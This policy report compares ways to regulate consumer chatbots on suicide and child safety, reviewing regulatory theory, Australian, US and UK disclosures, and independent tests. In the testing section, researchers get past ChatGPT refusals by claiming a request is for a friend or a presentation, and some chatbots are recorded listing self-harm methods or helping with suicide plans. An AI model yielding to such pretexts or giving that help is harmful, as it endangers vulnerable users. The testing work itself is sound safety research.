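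The best argument for a national law is that companies otherwise have to follow many different state laws. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) calls the resulting rules "increasingly fragmented". But Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) describes the laws that states have adopted as "broadly similar".

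Each description is accurate for a different part of the laws. A company could satisfy nearly all the reminder rules by showing every user a notice at the start and every hour, and Gluck expects some to standardise this way. The vaguer duties are harder to meet with a single approach. A company with excellent safeguards might satisfy Oregon's requirement of reasonable measures and still break Connecticut's law with the same model, because a harmful reply to a child was foreseeable.

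## What theory and other industries predict

A legislature choosing between requiring an hourly notice and imposing a duty to take reasonable measures faces a question that scholars of regulation studied long before chatbots existed. These scholars have several theories about how to make companies behave well, and researchers have tested parts of those theories on factories, mostly using records of toxic chemicals. Each theory depends on someone finding out what companies do, which is particularly hard with chatbots.

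### Rules and broad standards

A rule fixes in advance what a company must do. A broad standard states a general aim, such as taking reasonable care, and leaves a regulator or court to decide afterwards whether the company met it. Australia's industry standards can contain either. A rule is harder to write than a broad standard because its drafters have to foresee the situations it will cover, but it is easier to apply because a broad standard requires someone to judge each case. Rules therefore suit conduct that is much the same every time, such as displaying a notice, while broad standards suit conduct that varies, such as replying to a person in distress.

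Rules can also miss their purpose. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, give the example of a ban on AI developers using data about race. A model could still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban could stop developers from checking whether it did. A rule that a chatbot must show a crisis number whenever a message contains the word "suicide" would interrupt a history student who used the word and miss someone who writes that their family would be better off without them.

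Coglianese, a law professor, and Crum, a computer scientist, conclude that AI is too varied and changes too fast to be regulated mainly by fixed rules. Sir Jeremy Wright defended the UK's duty of care on similar grounds. But Coglianese and Crum accept narrow rules for well-defined risks, and suggest that a law might require chatbots to offer a crisis hotline to users who ask how to harm themselves.

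### Making companies plan

Management-based regulation requires a company to work out what could go wrong, plan procedures to prevent it, carry them out, record the results and update the plan. A regulator or auditor may then check its work. The UK's risk assessments and those that Adam's Law requires in California are both examples. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory in 2003, arguing that companies know more than anyone else about their risks and how to control them.

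A duty to plan can change what a company does even if the law doesn't specify the plan's contents. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, point out that looking for improvements costs money, so a company may never find changes that would benefit both itself and the public. Once the law requires the company to look for them, it will tend to adopt the ones that pay for themselves.

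Many of the experts at the Harvard workshop that Coglianese and Nash describe doubted that planning alone would persuade companies to make large investments or change their business strategies. A chatbot provider that had to study its conversations about self-harm might find a cheap change that prevented many bad replies, but it would be less willing to remove a memory feature that keeps lonely users coming back.

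*Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004) describes a model in which planning duties are likely to be more cost-effective than other kinds of regulation when companies differ widely, the risk is hard to measure, its extent is uncertain, and ordinary rules would require the regulator to gather a great deal of information. Chatbots fit these conditions well.

They fit the conditions for success less well. The workshop's participants thought that planning duties need a clear goal, measurements that allow comparisons between companies and over time, and incentives large enough to matter. These were judgements and not experimental results, but they create a problem for the theory, because planning duties are most attractive where risks are hard to measure but work best where someone can measure the results. Coglianese and Lazer warned that the conditions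 that prevent a government from setting precise standards may also prevent it from recognising good management.

### Persuasion with sanctions in reserve

Responsive regulation is a theory about how to enforce a law, whatever form the law takes. Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), recommend combining persuasion with sanctions. They picture enforcement as a pyramid, and *Brief book review* (2020) describes its levels. At the bottom, the regulator explains the purpose of the law and asks the company to comply. Warning letters and civil penalties come next, with criminal penalties or the loss of a licence at the top. The regulator moves up only when a company fails to cooperate, and it forgives the company once it behaves, a strategy game theorists call tit-for-tat.

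Persuasion costs a regulator less than punishment when a company means well. It can also work on a company that doesn't, if the company expects something worse to follow. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite suggested that the most effective regulators may be "Benign Big Guns", which can rely on persuasion because they have severe sanctions and a range of lesser ones. eSafety's powers over chatbots roughly fit this description, ranging from requests for reports to a court-ordered shutdown.

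Tit-for-tat fails if the regulator can't tell whether a company is cooperating. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) observed that researchers had studied at length how inspectors negotiate on site, and asked what the theories could offer a regulator that struggled to detect violations. A chatbot regulator has no obvious site to visit. Ayres and Braithwaite also argued for giving interest groups more power. That could help here, because a children's charity can open an account and test a chatbot itself.

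### A deterrence calculation

A simple calculation shows how much detection matters. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a chatbot company has revenue of $10 billion a year and the maximum fine is 5% of revenue, or $500 million. Each year there is a 2% chance that the regulator catches the company breaking the law and fines it in full. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it:

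$500 million × 2% = $10 million a year

A safety measure that costs $30 million a year is not worth buying just to avoid fines, even if it removes any chance of one. It would pay for itself if the regulator raised the chance of detection above 6%. At 10%, the expected penalty would be $50 million.

No safety measure makes a chatbot perfect, so a more realistic one might only halve the chance of a fine.

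| Yearly chance of a full fine | Expected penalty | Yearly saving if the measure halves the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 million | $5 million |
| 6% | $30 million | $15 million |
| 10% | $50 million | $25 million |
| 12% | $60 million | $30 million |

The imperfect measure doesn't break even until the chance of a fine reaches 12%.

Legislators could raise the maximum fine instead. At a 2% chance of detection, the maximum would have to be $1.5 billion, or 15% of revenue, for even the perfect measure to be worth its cost. With the UK's limit of 10%, the expected penalty would be only $20 million. Australia's codes cap the fine at A$54.6 million whatever the company's size, so the expected penalty would be about A$1.1 million.

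Starting with persuasion reduces the expected penalty further. A company that expects a warning before any fine has no purely financial reason to act until the warning arrives. Australia's codes had this weakness, because a company risked a fine only if it disobeyed a direction from eSafety. Responsive regulation therefore depends on companies having other reasons to behave well before the regulator contacts them.

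The calculation leaves those reasons out. Bad publicity can cost a company customers. Injured people can sue in several US states, and one large award could exceed $10 million. Insurers have an interest in inspecting the companies whose claims they pay, and three of the workshop's presenters proposed pilot studies of compulsory insurance with private inspections. Managers and staff may also care about safety for its own sake. Robert Kagan studied pulp and paper mills in four countries and found that the managers he called "true believers" did more than the law required and got better environmental results than reluctant compliers.

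The $30 million is also incomplete, because a safety measure that makes a chatbot less engaging can lose the company users. Pressure from reputation, lawsuits and insurance also depends on someone discovering the harm, so it is weakest in the private conversations that a regulator can't see. Staff values can influence a company even when harm goes undetected, but outsiders can't verify them.

### Responsible Care

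The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an example of an industry code without penalties. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the programme in 1989 and required all members to take part. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for reducing pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association did not require outside verification. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

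King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of the programme with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the emissions reports that the federal government requires from manufacturing plants, for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. In 1990, 130 of these companies were members, and by 1996, 160 were. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business and compared that with what the plant reported.

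Members started out polluting more than similar companies and improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, so they were more confident that the programme had failed to help than that it had done harm. Weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone looking only at the total might have thought the code had worked.

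In the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that companies choose whether to join. A company might join because it finds pollution hard to reduce and wants advice, which would make the programme look worse than it is. To correct for this, they used factors that should affect whether a company joins but not the pollution at the plant being studied, such as regulations on the company's other plants. Among 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found no average reduction in pollution relative to plant size. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised air pollution by 7% to 9% after weighting for toxicity and size. Their final estimate of the increase was about 15%.

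King and Lenox suggest that the code acted as a "smoke screen". It made good and bad companies look alike, and after an accident it let a company defend itself by saying it had followed accepted practice. This worked only because outsiders found it hard to judge each company's performance.

Responsible Care was voluntary and had no regulator behind it, whereas eSafety's chatbot codes bound the whole sector and could lead to fines, so these results do not show that the Australian codes were bound to fail. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, is a closer comparison. According to King and Lenox, Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its assessments to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox infer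 from the contrast with Responsible Care that industry codes may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can examine individual companies.

### Studies of planning duties

During the 1990s, fourteen American states required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, found that plants with a duty to plan cut their releases more than plants elsewhere did. The data covered just over 31,000 plants, according to Stavins and Miller, and Coglianese and Nash put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds. The result is encouraging for duties of care, because the laws required companies to plan but did not limit pollution. However, states choose which laws to pass, so other policies or local pressure could explain some of the difference.

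The difference in Bennear's study could also reflect what companies had to report. Factories in Massachusetts had to report a chemical only if they used more than a set amount. A plant that dropped just below that amount could stop reporting, and its remaining pollution would disappear from the record. Stavins and Miller found that this might account for up to 40% of the state's reported decline. These gaps in reporting could also make rankings of factories unreliable. Stavins and Miller's analysis covered only Massachusetts, so it does not show how much of the difference in Bennear's study was real.

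Chatbot companies could produce a similar effect by changing what they count. A provider that narrowed its definition of a suicidal conversation would report fewer cases without making anyone safer. Better monitoring can also make a company look worse. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* finds that a regulator's ability to monitor pollution could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether the regulator can verify them.

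Other studies from the Harvard workshop had mixed results. Richard Andrews and his collaborators surveyed 3,200 factories, some of which had adopted environmental management systems because customers insisted. Managers at those factories reported more progress than managers at factories without such systems on energy use, recycling and spills, but not on air and water emissions, which the law already regulated. This suggests that planning may help most with problems that specific rules don't cover, though the survey relied on companies' own accounts.

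Jason Scott Johnston examined a voluntary programme for metal finishers that attracted about 300 firms. Many of the improvements it appeared to produce had taken place before it began. Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson studied a campaign to make the Charles River in Boston fit for fishing and swimming by 2005. The water became much cleaner, but they attributed much of the improvement to the inspections and penalties that accompanied the goal.

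Coglianese and Crum also cite research showing that foodborne illness decreased after food companies had to identify and control the points where contamination could occur. This example is encouraging because it concerns harm to people and not just company procedures. But testing a chatbot is harder than testing meat for bacteria, because the chatbot's responses depend on what users say to it, which testers have to predict.

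### From factories to chatbots

Harm from chatbots is harder to measure than the chemical releases examined in studies of Responsible Care. A pound of arsenic is the same whoever measures it, while a chatbot's reply depends on the user, the wording and everything said earlier in the conversation. The studies could also add different chemicals together by weighting them for toxicity, but there is no agreed scale for deciding how many flattering replies are as harmful as one set of instructions for self-harm.

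The pollution records had faults, since the companies supplied them, but the law required every large plant to report the same chemicals in the same way. King and Lenox acknowledged that they were studying one of the most measured industries in a country with elaborate rules on public reporting. They said similar research on many other industries would be almost impossible, and this is currently true of chatbots.

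King and Lenox mention that the US film industry's trade association uses an independent board to rate films, though they did not test how well the ratings work. Films, like chatbots, can produce harmful words and images, but the board can watch a whole film before release, and audiences then see the same film. No board could review a chatbot's conversations in advance, because the chatbot writes its replies as each conversation happens.

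Chatbots are in one respect easier to check than factories, because members of the public can question a chatbot but can't take samples inside a chemical plant. A provider can also improve a model within weeks, whereas King and Lenox found that emissions often stayed flat for years until a factory installed new equipment.

The prediction that a code without outside checks will shelter poor performers still holds despite these differences, and is probably stronger for chatbots because outsiders have less information. A statute could also create a smoke screen. The UK's safe harbour, for example, protects a provider that follows Ofcom's measures, even if its chatbot behaves worse than a competitor's. The theory's prediction that bad companies will join a code to improve their image matters less, because Australia's codes and the UK's duties apply whether or not companies volunteer. It could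 still apply to the EU's voluntary code.

Bennear's result is harder to apply to chatbot providers. Because providers can study their own chatbots' conversations, a duty to plan should still make them look for problems and fix those that cost little to fix. But the factories in her study also had to report their emissions publicly, and chatbot providers do not have to publish anything comparable about harmful replies. Without such reports, a planning duty could produce smaller improvements, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had produced any.

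Responsive regulation faces a statistical problem, because even a careful company's chatbot will sometimes fail. Suppose one chatbot fails in 0.1% of sensitive conversations and another in 1%. A regulator runs 100 independent tests on each and gets tougher with any company whose chatbot fails even once. It would pursue the better company about 10% of the time and miss the worse one about 37% of the time. If it ran 1,000 tests and acted only after five failures, it would pursue the better company less than 1% of the time and miss the worse one about 3% of the time. Tit-for-tat can therefore work on chatbots, but only if the regulator runs many tests and decides beforehand how many failures it will tolerate.

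Specific rules on fixed features, such as notices and session limits, fare best in the comparison, and companies have a stronger incentive to comply where a breach is easy to detect. But they may concentrate on the features outsiders can check and neglect the rest of the conversation. If a rule required only a crisis number, a chatbot could comply with a reply that also gave instructions for self-harm.

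## What companies disclose under legal compulsion

A regulator can order a chatbot company to answer questions about practices outsiders cannot see. Australia has published the most detailed answers so far. On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent transparency notices to the makers of four companion apps: Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. The companies risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day for not complying, according to Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety*. eSafety published a summary of their answers in March 2026.

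The notices required the companies to report how they met the Basic Online Safety Expectations, the Australian government's statement of what online services should do to protect users. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* explains that the Online Safety Act lets the regulator demand such reports and publish summaries of them. The disclosures therefore resulted from a statutory information power, not from Australia's co-regulatory industry codes.

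### What the four companies reported

eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers July to September 2025. The questions dealt with age checks, enforcement of the companies' own rules, safety staff, training data, and filters on users' prompts and the chatbots' replies. eSafety also asked about red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

None of the four had a reliable way to keep children out of adult features. They relied on app store ratings, asking users their age, or both. When Chai found a user below its minimum age, it took no action, while the other three suspended or banned the account. Character.AI had a version for under-18s with stricter filters and a notice after an hour's use, but a child could avoid it by giving a false age. Chub AI said it had blocked explicit characters in Australia since July. Australians who searched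 for some of its characters saw a message saying that the law restricted the content and advising them, "Please use a VPN", a tool that can hide a user's location.

The table shows what the companies reported about self-harm and safety staff.

| Company | Checks on users' prompts | Checks on chatbot replies | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | On all models | On all relevant models | 37 |
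| Chai | None on 22% of models | None on one model, which a partner hosted | 6.5 |
| Chub AI | None | None | 0 |
| Nomi | None on 50% of models | On some models | 0 |

The staff numbers are not quite comparable. Character.AI counted engineers who spent at least half their time on safety, while Chai included some who spent up to 40%. Nomi's figure of zero means that none of its seven employees had safety as their main job, though the company said they shared the work.

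The percentages for filters are also easy to misread because they count models, not conversations. Each app ran on several models, and Nomi's figures are consistent with a total of six. Half of Nomi's models did not check prompts for self-harm, including the one it had developed itself. If most users talked to that model, the share of conversations without these checks could have been much higher than 50%.

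A company has little reason to tell a regulator falsely that it has no safety staff or does not filter for self-harm, so such an admission is fairly good evidence even without an inspection. Claims that a safeguard exists deserve more caution because they make the company look better.

All four companies reported changes after the period covered by the notices. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed open-ended chat for under-18s. Chai now requires a subscription to chat in Australia. Nomi added a hidden instruction telling its chatbots to reject encouragement of self-harm and, according to eSafety, has promised further age checks. Chub AI withdrew from Australia.

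The notices probably added to the pressure on these companies, but it is hard to know how much they caused. Chai told eSafety that free access had ended as of 8 March 2026, the day before the chatbot code came into force. Character.AI was already defending an American lawsuit over a teenager's death. eSafety's press release lists Chub AI's withdrawal among the changes since the notices, but its full report dates the withdrawal to 1 October 2025, fifteen days before eSafety sent them. eSafety may have contacted the company earlier, since the full report links the withdrawal to eSafety's engagement with providers.

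### Where the answers fall short

eSafety did not test the apps or independently check the answers. This matters most for Chai. eSafety found that Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm in their prompts. Elsewhere in the same report, Chai says that it passed such messages to a special model that provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". Perhaps the resources were not what eSafety meant by support, or perhaps Chai's description was generous. A tester with an account could have gathered useful evidence in a few minutes.

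There is a second conflict over Nomi. In the text of its report, eSafety says that Nomi did not check replies for self-harm on 17% of its models, but the description of the accompanying chart gives 17% as the share that Nomi did check. Readers cannot tell which is wrong because the companies' full answers are not public.

eSafety also asked how accurate the filters were. Chub AI had no error rates for any of its tools. Nomi said it had once had figures for some tools but no longer recorded them. Chai described its error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said its methods did not produce an error rate, but that it measured precision (the share of flagged messages that really are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful messages that the filter catches). eSafety's summary gives no values for either.

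Better answers to eSafety's question would not have helped much, because eSafety defined the error rate as the percentage of all predictions that are wrong, which is a poor measure when the harm is rare. OpenAI estimates that 500 in every million messages show signs of suicidal thinking. At that rate, a filter that never flagged anything would have an error rate of 0.05%. A filter that caught 99% of those messages but raised about 10,000 false alarms per million messages would have an error rate of about 1%, twenty times higher. Recall, the share of those messages that a filter catches, would show the difference, at 0% for the first filter and 99% for the second.

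Counts of user complaints have a similar weakness, because a company's count can be low if it has few users, a poor reporting button or weak rules. Character.AI confirmed 642 reports about self-harm during the three months, Chai 28 and Nomi two. But Character.AI is much more popular, at least among Australian children, and eSafety did not publish the companies' total numbers of users or conversations. Chub AI's terms of service did not mention self-harm, so its users had no rule on it to report breaches of.

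Questions about particular tools can also miss what a company does instead. All four companies said they did not use sentiment analysis, software that classifies text as positive, negative or neutral. Chai argued that sentiment analysis suits fiction badly, and said the company instead classified what users were trying to do. Nomi said its language model learned to recognise distress during training. eSafety's question established only that the companies did not use sentiment analysis, and either alternative could work better or hardly at all.

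All four companies said they did some red-teaming. Chub AI added that it had changed nothing as a result during the period. A regulator that asked only whether the company tested its models would not have learned this.

The largest gap is that eSafety's notices covered companion apps and produced no information about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In eSafety's survey, 79% of Australian children had used an assistant or a companion app, but only 8% had used a companion app.

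### The American inquiry

On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven larger companies to provide information: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used its 6(b) power, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Most of the seven offer general-purpose assistants, so the inquiry could fill the gap that eSafety left.

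The FTC's questions are also usefully broader. It asked how companies make money from users' engagement, develop and approve characters, use what people tell their chatbots, and measure, test and monitor harm before and after release. The question about money matters because a company may keep a feature for commercial reasons even when it knows the feature makes lonely users more dependent. eSafety's published findings contain nothing comparable.

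The FTC has not yet published any findings. In June 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating and sending data, and that he expected to release a report "sometime next year". These studies usually take about five years. Ferguson said he had kept the list of companies short because he did not want to describe an industry that had since changed.

That has partly happened already. ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5 when the FTC sent its orders, and OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 Astra a year later. Answers from 2025 about filters and test scores will be mainly of historical interest by 2027, though those about business incentives should stay relevant longer.

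Ferguson also hopes the answers will help the FTC judge whether companies' public claims about their products are false. This could make voluntary safety statistics more trustworthy, since a misleading figure might become evidence of deception. Separately from the companion study, the FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, as CBS News reported in October 2026 in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

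### Records in the UK and California

UK law has given the public little comparable information about chatbots. Ofcom can demand risk assessments and observe tests, which are stronger powers than sending a questionnaire, but the public generally sees the results only if Ofcom publishes them. For assistants outside the Online Safety Act, there is usually no such assessment for Ofcom to request.

Companies' first annual reports on crisis referrals under California's SB 243 are due on 1 July 2027. Until then, the law's main public result is the suicide protocols that companies must put on their websites. Anthropic has published one that fits the law's requirements but doesn't mention the law. According to the protocol, automated systems look for signs of suicidal thinking, and Claude's website then shows a banner leading to a helpline. The protocol contains no figures for how many banners users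 see or how many at-risk users the system misses.

An outsider can check part of this protocol by sending a message that should trigger the banner and seeing whether it appears. The protocol also shows why referral counts in next year's reports could be hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's system can show the banner to someone who is writing fiction about suicide or asking how to help a friend. If the company counted every banner as a referral, its total would include these users as well as people in danger. A company that showed banners only to users who described a plan to kill themselves would report a much lower total, even if its users were in the same condition.

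### What companies publish voluntarily

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how their models respond to people in distress. The findings eSafety published include no such figures from the companies it questioned. Outsiders could not reproduce most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures, and a company can make very different claims about the same product depending on which measure it chooses.

OpenAI measured its October 2025 update to GPT-5 in three ways. For each of three topics, software graded replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI also estimated how often the model gave unsatisfactory replies in recent real conversations. Clinicians judged more than 1,800 replies and compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. The table shows how far unsatisfactory replies fell on each measure.

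| Topic | Automated test | Real conversations | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | About 80% | 42% |

The first column is calculated from the pass rates OpenAI published. For psychosis and mania, the pass rate rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The clinicians used a different model as their baseline, which may explain some of the gap. All three measures improved, so the update probably helped. But a company free to publish only one of them could report a reduction of either 89% or 39%.

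The figures for real conversations are the most relevant to users. OpenAI reported that unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65%, but it did not publish the rate before or after, which matters most. A 65% reduction could be from 10% to 3.5%, which could leave a service in need of urgent repair, or from 0.1% to 0.035%, which could mean it is doing quite well.

An outsider cannot repeat these measurements without access to the conversations. According to a technical addendum from OpenAI, language models mark the replies automatically by checking whether each contains anything that the relevant company policy forbids. A stricter policy would produce a lower score for the same replies.

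Anthropic published a similar set of results in December 2025. They show how much the length of a test matters.

| Test on suicide and self-harm | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 (older) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 98.6% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Longer conversation | 86% | 78% | 56% |
| Recovery from a conversation that had already gone wrong | 91% | 73% | 36% |

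The percentages are the share of replies or scenarios that Anthropic judged appropriate. Opus 4.5 failed 1.4% of the single messages but 14% of the longer conversations. The two tests used different scenarios, so length may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a regulator that accepted only single-message scores would have seen almost no difference between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.1 failed nearly half of the longer conversations.

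Anthropic ran these tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude normally receives before a conversation on its website, to see the model's own tendencies more clearly. That is a sensible way to study a model, but the results do not describe the product people use, which includes both the system prompt and the crisis banner.

The distinction became important in June 2026, when Anthropic reported that its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had regressed in some of their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the website's system prompt had largely fixed this. Companies that build their own apps on the same models write their own instructions, so the fix would not automatically reach their users. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the regression, since no law covered in this report clearly required it to. A company under more commercial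 pressure might have left it out.

Companies publish less about children. Anthropic requires users of Claude's website to be adults but mainly relies on them to confirm this when they sign up. It also disables accounts if users reveal they are under 18 and a review confirms it. Its December 2025 post did not include how many accounts it had disabled or how many children it had missed. Teenagers do use Claude, and Common Sense Media, after testing it, advised them not to use it for mental health support. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for under-18s. An outsider could test those limits with a child's account, but would need the older model to check whether they had improved.

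### Making the answers comparable

GPT-5 scored 91% on OpenAI's self-harm test, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 91% on Anthropic's recovery test. The tests were different, so the match is a coincidence and neither score helps a parent decide which chatbot is safer. OpenAI used its own set of difficult conversations, while Anthropic had newer Claude models continue real conversations that older ones had sometimes handled badly.

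The companies cannot fix this just by publishing more, because they do not agree on what to measure. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that brings together AI companies and other organisations, found that the industry has not agreed on how to identify suicidal or self-harming users or on what a good reply is. eSafety defined harmful material in documents supplied with its notices, which helped it ask all four companies about the same things, but it did not give them a common test.

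A regulator could write a set of test conversations, define an acceptable reply, and require every company to report its model's failures. Ofcom seems able to do this for services covered by the Online Safety Act, because it can require a company to create information in response to a request. Companies could train their models to pass a test they had seen, so the regulator would have to keep some of the conversations secret until the test.

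The regulator could then check the answers with relatively few tests. Suppose a company reported no failures in 3,000 independent tests, but its chatbot's true failure rate was 1%. A regulator that ran 300 similar tests would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. One failure would not prove that the company had lied. A true rate of 0.1% is about the highest that fits a clean run of 3,000, and a chatbot with that rate would also fail at least once in about a quarter of such checks. Three or more failures would be much harder to attribute to chance.

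Some tools for outside testing already exist. Anthropic has released Petri, software in which one AI model holds long conversations with another and a third grades the results. Anyone can use it to compare how readily different companies' models flatter users or go along with their delusions. The grader can make mistakes, and a simulated user may not behave like a real one, but outsiders can at least repeat the test and dispute the results.

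Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that Julie Inman Grant, the Australian Commissioner who sent the notices, called in November 2026 for regulators to have the skills and legal powers to examine AI systems independently. She argued that companies' policies and assurances cannot establish whether their safeguards work.

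## What tests of deployed chatbots find

Anyone with an account can check part of what a company says about its chatbot, and researchers did this many times in 2025 and 2026. Some used the ordinary app or website, with the filters, standing instructions and age settings that users get. Others used the API, which lets programmers send messages directly to the model. The API makes it practical to repeat a test thousands of times, but it leaves out most of the protections around the model. A bad API result may therefore be better evidence about another company's app built on the model than about the provider's own chatbot.

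### Direct questions about suicide

McBain and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, tested how chatbots answer single questions about suicide. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a review of the evidence, they put each of 30 questions to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100 times, collecting 9,000 replies. Thirteen psychologists and psychiatrists had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* explains that two of the researchers then marked whether each reply gave specific information.

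ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all refused to answer the riskiest questions, but they differed on less risky ones. In the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), one of the researchers said that ChatGPT answered a question about the deadliest kinds of poison every time, Claude answered some high-risk questions, and Gemini generally refused even low-risk ones. Gemini looks safest on this measure, but a chatbot that won't discuss suicide at all is not much use to a parent worried about a child.

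*Beyond Simulations* repeated the test on three later OpenAI models. The table shows how often each gave a direct answer.

| Clinicians' rating of the question | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (5 questions) | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Very high risk (6 questions) | 0% | 13.7% | 0.2% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.1's 13.7% comes from one question, which the model answered directly 81% of the time. Asking a question 100 times shows reliably how a model answers it, but five or six questions are too few to represent everything a suicidal person might ask. The results still show that a newer model can do worse on a given test than the one it replaces.

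The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reached harsher conclusions about ChatGPT. According to CommBox's *Fake friend*, a summary of CCDH's 2025 report, the group sent prompts about mental health, eating disorders and drugs to ChatGPT's API and judged 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) harmful. Its researchers also opened accounts as three 13-year-olds. When ChatGPT refused a request, they could often get an answer by saying it was for a friend or a presentation.

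CCDH then compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o and judged 63 of 120 GPT-5 replies harmful, against 52 of 120 for GPT-4o. If the two models were equally harmful, a gap this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, so the test is weak evidence for what Futurism called a clear downgrade. Some of the individual replies are more worrying. When asked for the most common methods of self-harm, GPT-5 listed six, while GPT-4o responded with advice to get help. But CCDH also counted a fictional suicide note against GPT-5, though a novelist might reasonably ask for one.

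OpenAI reported large improvements in GPT-5 at around the same time. CCDH's findings and OpenAI's can both be right, because CCDH tested the August 2025 version and OpenAI's best figures are for the October update. The two organizations also used different prompts and definitions of a bad reply.

### Companion apps against assistants

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, published in JAMA Network Open, is the best early comparison of the two kinds of chatbot. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 companion apps and ten general-purpose assistants. One researcher played a teenager in three situations: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two paediatricians scored the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

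| Conversations in which the chatbot | Companion apps (45) | Assistants (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Replied appropriately | 22% | 83% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more help | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |

Each chatbot had only one conversation about each situation, so the results are much stronger evidence about the two groups than about any one product. The gap between the groups is too large to attribute to chance, and it supports the decision of several US states to start with companion apps. But the assistants had a median of 152 million visits a month, compared with 1.8 million for companion apps, so an assistant can fail more people even if it fails less often.

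Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested the products through their public interfaces and in longer conversations. Most of them work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator. Between May and July 2026, a language model played six suicidal users, including a teenage boy, a teenage girl and an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The user had thoughts of suicide in half of the conversations and was planning it in the rest. GPT-5.4 checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or helping with a plan.

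| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "bully" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "best friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok's result poses the most difficulty for legislators, because a law limited to companion apps could miss a general-purpose assistant that performs just as badly. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but still gave many harmful replies. When the user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, Grok's rate of harmful replies rose from 65% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23% to 10%.

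Liao and colleagues also found that companion apps referred users to crisis services only 5.4% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the assistants. Brewster and colleagues had found a similar gap a year earlier, with human scorers and different users. The agreement between the two studies is useful because the New York and California laws require these referrals.

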